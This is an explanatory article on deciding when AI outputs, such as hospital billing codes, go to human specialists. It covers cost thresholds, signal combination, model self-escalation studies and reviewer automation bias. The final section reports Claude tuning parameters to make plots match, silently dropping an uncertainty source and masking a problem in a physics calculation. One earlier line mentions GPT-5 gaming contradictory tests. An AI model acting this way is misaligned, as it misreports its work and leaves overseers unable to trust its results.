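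Learning to defer compares the expected loss if the model handles a particular case with the expected loss if the specialist does, including the specialist's fee. Systems usually learn this comparison from past cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes one method, which estimates the uncertainty of both the model and the expert and uses these estimates to choose between them.

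The two approaches can disagree about which case to send. Suppose the program has a 20% chance of miscoding a routine hip fracture, and a coder has a 2% chance. For a letter with a badly described operation, the chances are 30% and 28%. With a cost ratio of 20, Chow's rule would escalate both and put the second letter first. But checking the first saves (0.20 − 0.02) × 20 − 1 = 2.6 times the cost of a check, while checking the second loses 0.6 times that cost. The second letter should probably go to the surgeon who wrote it instead of the coder.

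The right choice can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) compares the model's error with the expert's current error rate instead of a fixed one. A new coder might not be worth consulting about rare operations in the first month but could be by the end of the year.

### A worked example

Suppose a program assigns 1,000 codes, of which 100 are wrong, so the base rate is 10%. A signal flags 60 of the 100 wrong codes (a true-positive rate of 60%) and 90 of the 900 right ones (a false-positive rate of 10%). Of the 150 flagged codes, 60 are wrong (40%), compared with 40 of the 850 unflagged codes (about 4.7%).

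With a cost ratio of 4, the manager should escalate any code with an error probability above 25%. She sends the flagged codes to the coder and accepts the rest. With a ratio of 20, the limit is 5%. She does the same, but only just, because the unflagged codes are wrong 4.7% of the time. With a ratio of 50, the limit is 2%. Both groups have error rates above that, so she escalates every code, whether or not it is flagged.

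If only 10 of the 1,000 codes are wrong, a base rate of 1%, the same signal flags 6 wrong codes and 99 right ones. A flagged code is wrong only about 5.7% of the time, and an unflagged one about 0.4% of the time. With a ratio of 4, the manager should now ignore the signal and accept every code. With a ratio of 20 or 50, she should escalate only the flagged codes.

The table gives the total cost for 1,000 codes, with one escalation costing 1 and a coder who is always right.

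| Base rate | Cost ratio | Accept everything | Escalate flagged codes | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 400 | 310 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 2,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 5,000 | 2,150 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4 | 40 | 121 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 200 | 185 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 305 | 1,000 |

This signal is useful only when the cost of a missed error, divided by the cost of a specialist's check, falls within a certain range. At a base rate of 10% the range is 2.5 to about 21, and at 1% it is 17.5 to about 224. Below the range, even flagged codes aren't worth checking, and above it, unflagged codes are worth checking too. To decide whether to act on the signal, a manager needs to know the base rate and the cost ratio as well as the signal's true-positive and false-positive rates.

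Using the signal also costs money. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a cheap screening step that decides which AI outputs get a full review, notes that screening saves money only if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. At a base rate of 10% and a ratio of 20, following the signal for 1,000 codes costs as much as 950 escalations, compared with 1,000 for escalating everything, which saves 0.05 escalations, or $0.15, per code. A program that compares repeated answers might cost less than $0.15 per code, but an employee searching a catalogue for citations would not.

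The conclusion for a ratio of 50 depends on the coder always being right. If the coder is wrong 5% of the time, escalating everything costs 3,500, because 50 wrong codes remain. Escalating only the flagged codes costs about 2,525. The coder is slightly more likely than the program to be wrong about an unflagged code, so escalating those codes wastes time and adds errors. When specialists make mistakes, a signal can therefore help decide which outputs to escalate, even at stakes where it would make no difference if they were always right.

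### Combining signals

Odds make it easier to combine signals. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a code is wrong are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.6/0.1 = 6. This gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%, as before.

If a second signal with the same rates also flags the code, and the two are independent among wrong codes and among right ones, the odds are multiplied by 6 again, to 36 to 9, which is a probability of 80%. But if the second signal always fires with the first, it adds no information and the probability is still 40%. A manager who counted it anyway would think the risk was twice as high as it is.

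Most pairs of signals partly overlap. The multiplier for the second signal should be calculated only from outputs that the first has already flagged. If the second fires on 90% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones, the multiplier is only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the probability rises from 40% to 46%. Repeating a question and rewording it are likely to overlap, since both measure how consistently the model gives the same answer. A missing citation and an impossible mean have less in common, although one faulty run could produce both.

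Experiments on models that process images and text show how much signals can overlap. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), two uncertainty scores caught 88.5% and 90.6% of hallucinations. Flagging an output when either score was high caught 92.4%, compared with the 98.9% expected if their misses had been independent. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that several detection methods partly tracked a single feature, the position of a word in the text. Position alone had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding all the methods raised it to 0.89, so different kinds of signal did add some information.

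Combining signals can also work worse than using the best one alone. Pawar and colleagues tested a method that uses semantic entropy when repeated answers fall into several groups and token probabilities when they all fall into one. On GPT-5.4's summaries of financial texts, the method had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, while graded similarity alone reached 0.75.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee a lower cost. Yu and colleagues combined six groups of signals, which raised the AUROC from 0.869 for the classifier's confidence alone to 0.889. But with the cost of a review set at 1, decisions based on the combination cost 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for confidence alone. The threshold for "cool" predictions was 1%, and the researchers had only 1,195 days of data, about 98 of them with errors, to learn to recognize a 1% risk. Dropping any one group of signals changed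 the cost by no more than 0.011.

An organisation with a few hundred checked outputs can measure how often its signals occur together. Without that data, the manager should count repeated answers, rewordings and the model's stated confidence as one piece of evidence, and give extra weight only to a signal that arises in a different way.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A team can use a risk-coverage curve to choose a threshold from past results. To draw the curve, they rank previously checked outputs from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of outputs, counted from the top of the ranking, that would be accepted without a check, and risk is the error rate among them.

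Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured how the error rate varied with confidence for a small model that reads reports of medical trials and classifies the effect of a treatment. Of the model's 1,218 answers, 7.3% were wrong. The error rate fell to 2.6% among the most confident 80% of answers, and the most confident 35% contained no errors.

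The 2.6% is an average, so comparing it with the threshold would be a mistake. The manager needs to know the risk of the next answer she is thinking of accepting. Li's figures divide the answers into three groups:

| Confidence | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |
| Next 45% | 548 | 25 | 4.6% |
| Lowest 20% | 243 | 64 | 26% |

With a cost ratio of 20, a user would accept the first two groups, since 4.6% is just under the limit of 5%. With a ratio of 50, the middle group should go to a specialist as well. With a ratio of 4, even the lowest group is barely worth escalating. The first group had no errors in 427 answers, but if the answers were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

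The curve shows which answers to hand over, but it doesn't show whether the next decision-maker will do better. Li also tried sending the least confident answers to a larger general model, which was right on 87.5% of all questions, compared with 92.7% for the small model. Sending it 10% of the answers raised combined accuracy to 93.4%, but sending it half reduced accuracy to 87.7%. A human specialist who knew less about the task than the first model could reduce accuracy in the same way.

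### When specialists have too little time

The rule so far applies when a coder is always available at $3 per check. If the program flags 150 codes and the coder has time for only 100, the manager has to rank them. Yu and colleagues prove that the best choice is to review the cases with the largest expected savings, and to stop early if the next review would cost more than it saves. Checking a code with a 10% chance of causing a $500 loss saves an average of $47 after the $3 cost. Checking one with a 40% chance of causing a $60 loss saves an average of $21. The coder should therefore check the first code before the second, even though the first is much less likely to be wrong.

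Park, Kim and colleagues add in *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) that some errors are easier to correct than others. To rank answers for review, they multiply the risk by the impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct the error, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Their method selected about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but it selected about 102 errors with a clear correction, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk.

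A serious drawback for the manager is that this method never selected answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, because the researchers had rated these hard to repair. It also left more of the severe errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did. The researchers' main measure counts only repairs, but a hospital coder who can't determine the right code can still stop the bill, which may be the most valuable thing the coder does. Ease of repair should therefore count for less when a specialist can block an output as well as fix it.

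Deferring a question also delays every question that joins the queue after it, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts that delay against deferring. The best policy still defers questions below a confidence threshold, but the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. A question arrives every round, and experts complete a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the 4-to-1 ratio of error to review penalties would give a threshold of 75%. With it, the threshold is never above about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

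The manager can approximate this. Suppose 30 letters are waiting and the coder checks 10 a day. If each day's delay costs half as much as a check, escalating one more letter costs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 checks. If an error costs as much as 20 checks, the threshold drops from 95% to 87.5%. This estimate ignores the delay to later letters, so the best threshold would be even lower. If the queue keeps lowering the threshold, that is also a good reason to hire another coder.

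Saketos and colleagues point out that the manager learns whether a code was right only if she escalates it. If the first few checks happen to make a type of output look safe, she may stop checking it and never discover the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Learning from reviews matters because some signals are much less informative than they appear. On medical exam questions, a policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning policy. The experiments used small models and assumed that experts are always right. A simple precaution is to send the coder a random sample of unflagged codes every week.

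### Deciding on the manager's report

The manager has to decide whether to install the billing program. Suppose a day of an engineer's and a coder's time costs $800, and installing a bad program would cost $80,000 in rebilling before anyone noticed. The mistake would cost 100 times as much as the review, so she should escalate unless the report is at least 99% likely to be right. If one in ten such reports is wrong, as in the auditors' sample described at the beginning, even a report without warning signs is unlikely to reach 99%, so she should escalate this one regardless of the signals.

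The signals are still useful because she can use them to decide whom to ask and what to send. Montreuil and colleagues study these two choices together, since the same information can help one expert a lot and another hardly at all. The engineer needs the log and the result files to check the ward table, while the coder needs the untraceable claim about human error.

The engineer should go first so that the coder doesn't spend time on invented figures. The coder can then code a fresh sample of letters without seeing the program's answers, and the engineer can run the program on the same sample. The manager should base the decision on that result, not on a revised version of the report.

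If she installs the program, the decision for each letter is different. The cost ratio for a single code is about 20, and a check takes five minutes. If the new sample shows an error rate of about 10% and a signal as good as the worked example's, she should send the flagged codes to the coder and accept the rest, apart from the weekly random sample. If more than 5% of the unflagged codes are wrong, she should have the coder check every code or not use the program.

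### Should the stakes alone trigger a review?

Some organisations may prefer to review every high-stakes output, however reliable it looks. The best argument for this is that the required probabilities are too small to estimate. With a cost ratio of 1,000, a user would need to know that an output's risk of error is below 0.1% before skipping review, and none of the signals discussed so far can establish that for a single output. The problem is worse when a model makes the same error each time, because its repeated answers then agree.

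Signals can also fail without warning when conditions change. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. A rule based on the classifier's confidence escalated only 8.2% to 35.6% of days. Reviewing every day's output was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer. Similarly, a hospital that starts using its billing program in a new department should check every code there until it has measured the error rate.

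The argument for selecting cases by signals is that reviewing everything uses up specialists' time and can add errors, as it did in the worked example with a coder who was wrong 5% of the time. High stakes don't always justify using a specialist. On the original river, one policy caught 93.2% of the classifier's errors by reviewing 74.8% of days, at a cost of 1.244 per day, but adjusting the classifier to predict "warm" more readily, with no reviews, cost only 0.596.

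The formula largely settles the dispute. The stakes set the threshold, and the signals help estimate whether an output meets it. Reviewing every output makes sense when even the unflagged ones are too risky and the specialist is clearly better than the model at judging them, or when nobody has measured the error rate yet. In other cases, most of the outputs sent for review should be ones that signals flagged.

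Some rules take this decision away from the user by requiring a professional to check even outputs that look reliable. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using an AI tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional has to make that judgement. The prohibition does not mention approvals, so it treats wrongful denials and wrongful approvals differently. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), a case about fake citations, the High Court in England held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

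The European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that suit the risk and the context. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, which leaves room to choose which ones people review. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

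The manager should ask the hospital's legal department whether a law or a contract with an insurer requires a qualified coder to approve certain bills. If so, those bills go to the coder regardless of the cost ratio, and the manager can use signals only to decide which ones the coder should examine most closely.

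## Do models escalate at the right moments themselves?

The manager would not have to look for signals herself if her agent sent the codes that need review to a coder on its own. To do so, the agent would have to estimate its chance of being right and apply the cost threshold.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families, on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

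Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint, then made a prediction. One hint, for example, stated that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. Varying the percentage across hints showed how the model's escalation rate changed with its accuracy.

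The researchers fitted a straight line to these results to find the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be best, using the earlier formula 1 − 1/R.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
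| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. The line is a rough summary, though, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

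None of these thresholds is wrong, since nobody had told the models what an error cost, but a user can't guess them. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. With the hospital's cost ratio of 20, the threshold should be 95%. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a code with a 60% chance of being right, which saves one check at an expected cost of eight.

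### Estimating the risk is harder than applying the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints to find out how accurate the models assumed they were. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that implied 85% accuracy, they inferred that without the hint it was acting as if it were right 85% of the time. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, because removing the hint may change more than the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

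Averages can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one Wikipedia condition. It would therefore escalate loans it could handle and act on comments it would get wrong.

The researchers then tried to improve the decisions at a cost ratio of 4, where a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. They put the hints back, and in some runs also stated the cost of an error, let the model reason longer, or did both. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and escalating.

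| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without a stated cost are a little unfair to the models, because those prompts didn't include the cost ratio the researchers used for scoring. But even when the prompt gave the ratio, Qwen hardly improved unless it could also reason about the ratio.

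Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The examples showed how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in at least 98% of cases at cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did equally well on the film ratings, which were not part of its training.

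Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because the score averages over six cost ratios, and at the extreme ones a rough guess is good enough. At a ratio of 50, for example, the model should escalate almost everything whether its accuracy is 60% or 90%. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

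So a small model can learn the rule almost perfectly, and the rule is simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet. The hard part is estimating the chance of error. The hint supplied that estimate, but nobody supplies it in ordinary work.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same weakness by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The models had an even chance of being able to do each job, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted success more than half the time. Several Claude models earned more as they went on, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, but they got little better at telling which jobs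 they could do.

Other evidence suggests that models also fail to apply the rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. But the models declined about as rarely under high penalties as under low ones, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

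Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence from outside the models. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The correct rule removed much of the loss, but the models' confidence was still too high for it to work properly.

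A user can make up for a model's failure to apply the rule with one line of code, but bad estimates need training or outside data. Yang and colleagues' training improved a small model's predictions about which mathematics problems it could solve. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents doing household tasks in a text game. On every turn, the agent must state how likely it is to eventually succeed, and part of its reward depends on how well that estimate matches the outcome.

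### When a warning comes too late

In a job with many steps, such as billing, even an accurate warning comes too late if the agent has already sent the bills. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that what matters during a run is whether acting differently now would change the outcome, which a confidence score on the finished work can't show.

An agent's confidence in each step isn't enough to determine whether a whole job needs escalation. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right in 20-step jobs and always states 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on single steps, however its errors are distributed across jobs. If the errors are independent, only 36% of the jobs are error-free. If the agent instead gets every step wrong in one job out of 20 and makes no other errors, 95% of the jobs are error-free. In experiments by Lin and colleagues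 with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

A model's doubts partway through a job can also be misleading. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 software repairs and asked another copy of the same model how likely each attempt was to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate averaged 58% when the copy had seen a quarter of the run and 17% when it had seen three quarters. But the estimate fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A manager who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly every run. Once the work was finished, confidence was high again, averaging 61%, although only 27% of the repairs worked.

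*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reports better warnings from token probabilities. A small model wrote solutions to 257 short Python tasks, while a statistical program used the model's token probabilities to keep updating an estimate of the chance that the solution would pass its tests. If the estimate fell below 50%, a larger model took over, which happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, and the two models together generated slightly less text than the small one would have alone, because so many of the small model's attempts ended early.

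These warnings improved with time, from an AUROC of 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, so stopping early saves work but relies on weaker evidence. Shaikh also derives a simple rule for when to hand over. At step t of T, the agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the chance that the helper gets the task right, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and κ is the cost of each further step. The first two terms are the earlier rule for a specialist who makes mistakes. The last term raises the threshold when escalating would save many steps. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as escalating, and 50 steps remain that each cost 1% as much as escalating, the last term adds 2.5 percentage points.

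The rule doesn't account for what the agent might learn by continuing, so it escalates too early when further steps require few resources. In a simulation, the rule escalated 68% of cases and got 93.4% right, while a policy that also counted the value of waiting escalated 40% and got 96.0% right.

In Shaikh's experiment, the small model gets help from a stronger model rather than a person. A coder who answers the next day can't take over halfway through a sentence, so the savings wouldn't carry over to the hospital. On the other hand, a person might have solved some of the tasks that both models failed. The larger model, which comes from the same family, failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. Shaikh ran the experiment only once, with one pair of models on one benchmark.

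### Asking for a missing fact

When an agent lacks a fact that the person who set the task can supply without being a specialist, asking for it is clarification, not escalation. For example, a hospital manager can tell the agent which year's coding rules the hospital follows, but only a medical coder can say which rule covers an unusual operation. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) treats a question as worth asking if the missing fact could change the best decision. By that test, the agent should carry on without asking if both years' rules give the same code for a fracture.

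The best time to ask depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the run. The table shows the share of one set of short tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
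|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal soon does work it can't use, whereas an agent missing a data source can sometimes find one on its own. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but some of their own results contradict this. When a software task lacked a rule or limit, supplying it 90% of the way through still gave 68% success, compared with 56% without it. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

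On their own, the models asked questions too late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can't ask everything at the start, because many gaps become visible only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each fact by asking a simulated human the right question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 17%. The test is harsh, since missing one fact is enough to fail a task, but the models also missed many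 facts. Claude asked for 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.4 for 23%. When Claude could read the task description but not the database, it asked for 11%.

The manager should therefore tell the agent to read the letters and coding rules first, then ask its questions before assigning any codes. Training may eventually make such instructions unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions, and it solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

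### Self-escalation or an outside check?

The main argument for self-escalation is that the agent is present when the problem arises. If it had to guess which year's rules applied, someone who sees only the finished codes may never find out. The agent can also stop before doing harm, and asking takes almost no effort until a person has to answer. Giving an agent a way to ask may also prevent worse behaviour. GPT-5 gamed far fewer of the contradictory tests described earlier when it could flag the task for a human.

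Self-escalation depends on the same judgement that produced the error, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help. Shaikh simulated this by making some failing cases look like successes. With 30% of failing cases altered this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, although the agent needed just as much help.

An outside check can use rules that don't depend on the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating when the estimated chance of success is too low, when the agent is about to do something irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a set budget. The last two rules work even when the agent's confidence is high. They also interrupt many correct actions, so they are better suited to rare steps, such as sending a month's bills, than to frequent ones, such as choosing each code. For frequent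 decisions, an organisation can set the confidence threshold itself. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes, corrects its confidence scores against past results, chooses thresholds to meet a target error rate, and has a human as the final stage. Shaikh's statistical program is also an outside check, since the small model never triggers the request for help.

A second model is a less independent check than it seems. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different developers to forecast whether a repair would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs in the finished work raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, though these gains could be due to chance, and it didn't help GPT-5.2-Codex. The review also cost more than twice as much.

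The outside check should therefore decide whether to escalate, using the agent's requests for help as one signal. If the agent asks for a coder, the manager should usually send the code, because the agent has found a reason to doubt it despite tending to be overconfident. If the agent doesn't ask, she should apply the same threshold and random checks as before.

She can test how well the model chooses what to escalate by giving it a few hundred letters that a coder has already coded, then counting how many of its wrong codes and how many of its right codes it escalates. She needs to repeat the test for each new model, even one from the same developer, as the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shows.

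## Does the specialist catch what the model got wrong?

However a doubtful code reaches the clinical coder, the hospital gains only if the coder notices what is wrong with it. The coder can also do harm by changing a code that was right. Let w be the share of escalated outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the specialist corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the specialist changes to wrong ones. Each review then removes, on average,

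wd − (1 − w)f

errors. In the earlier worked example, a signal flagged 150 codes, of which 60 were wrong. A perfect coder, with d = 1 and f = 0, would remove all 60 errors. Real specialists do worse, and several recent experiments suggest how much worse.

### How many errors do doctors catch?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the system's citations supported its answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

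The study's counts imply that the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of these (34%), and in all 31 they had been right before seeing the system's answer. In 44 of the 92, the physician had also started out wrong, and none ended up with the right answer. When the system was right, the physicians still ended up wrong in 67 of 644 decisions (10%), mostly because they had started out wrong and didn't adopt the system's answer.

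At these rates, the hospital's coder would correct about 20 of the 60 wrong codes and introduce errors into about 9 of the 90 right ones, a net gain of 11. Reviewing the flagged codes would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least 14 times as much as a check. For a coder who made no mistakes, the threshold would be 2.5 times. Fewer than 5% of the unflagged codes are wrong, so reviewing them would add far more errors than it removed. These numbers are only an illustration, because a coder with the manual open should do better than a doctor answering exam questions.

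Other trials also found that doctors miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the planted errors didn't affect accuracy on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered ones was about 62%, so the physicians rejected the bad advice more often than they followed it.

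Doctors did worse when they edited drafts. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Thirteen to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, epocrates reports, which leaves a detection rate of 25% to 35%.

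Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcripts may be easy to check because a reviewer can compare the text with what somebody said. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output despite contrary information, and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the result. Experts may therefore be better reviewers than much of the older research suggests. But Chanda and colleagues also tested physicians in their own specialty, who still failed to correct two-thirds of the system's errors.

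These experiments all come from medicine, and most used written cases. A programmer can run the code under review, and a lawyer can look up a judgment, so they could catch errors at quite different rates.

### Why specialists miss errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. A coder makes the first kind by approving the wrong fracture code, and the other by missing a second diagnosis that the program left out. *For the record* describes errors of omission as particularly hard to avoid because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

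Apparent evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In some decisions in the dermatology study, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions when they judged that no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously.

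It is less clear how much fluent writing contributes. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident prose worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The consultant experiment is consistent with this idea, as graders found AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude toward AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the evidence on time pressure inconclusive, and none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of fatigue, though one would expect both to reduce corrections by making each check feel like more work.

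Real errors are also rarer than planted ones. Trials often make a third or a half of the AI's answers wrong, which may keep reviewers alert, whereas a coder who has just approved 50 correct codes has good reason to trust the next one. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, was designed to build up such trust. The first 10 suggestions shown to 27 radiologists were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, and the study can't show how much of the fall was due to the initial run of correct suggestions.

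Experience in the right field helps a reviewer catch some AI errors, but not enough to rely on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The manager should therefore match the coder to the case. Someone who mainly codes fractures may be little better than a layperson at spotting a mistake in the coding of a rare heart operation.

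### A physicist checks Claude's calculation

Each decision in these trials took minutes and had a known answer. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes what it takes to find errors in a much longer piece of work, a particle physics calculation he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through in the last two weeks of December 2025. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published his account in March 2026. It is one expert's report on one project, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

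The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. At one point in its distribution, the usual approximations give nonsensical results. Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He gave Claude only text instructions and did not edit any files.

After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and its plots agreed with a simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

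A term containing the logarithm of 3 looked wrong to Schwartz, and when he questioned it, Claude admitted that it had been masking a problem. The uncertainty band in a later plot was too good. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because its effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The derivations also contained statements with no supporting steps. According to one, a quantity grew linearly, but Claude found that the growth was quadratic when it derived the result from the beginning. A document meant to verify the formulas included coefficients that weren't in the paper.

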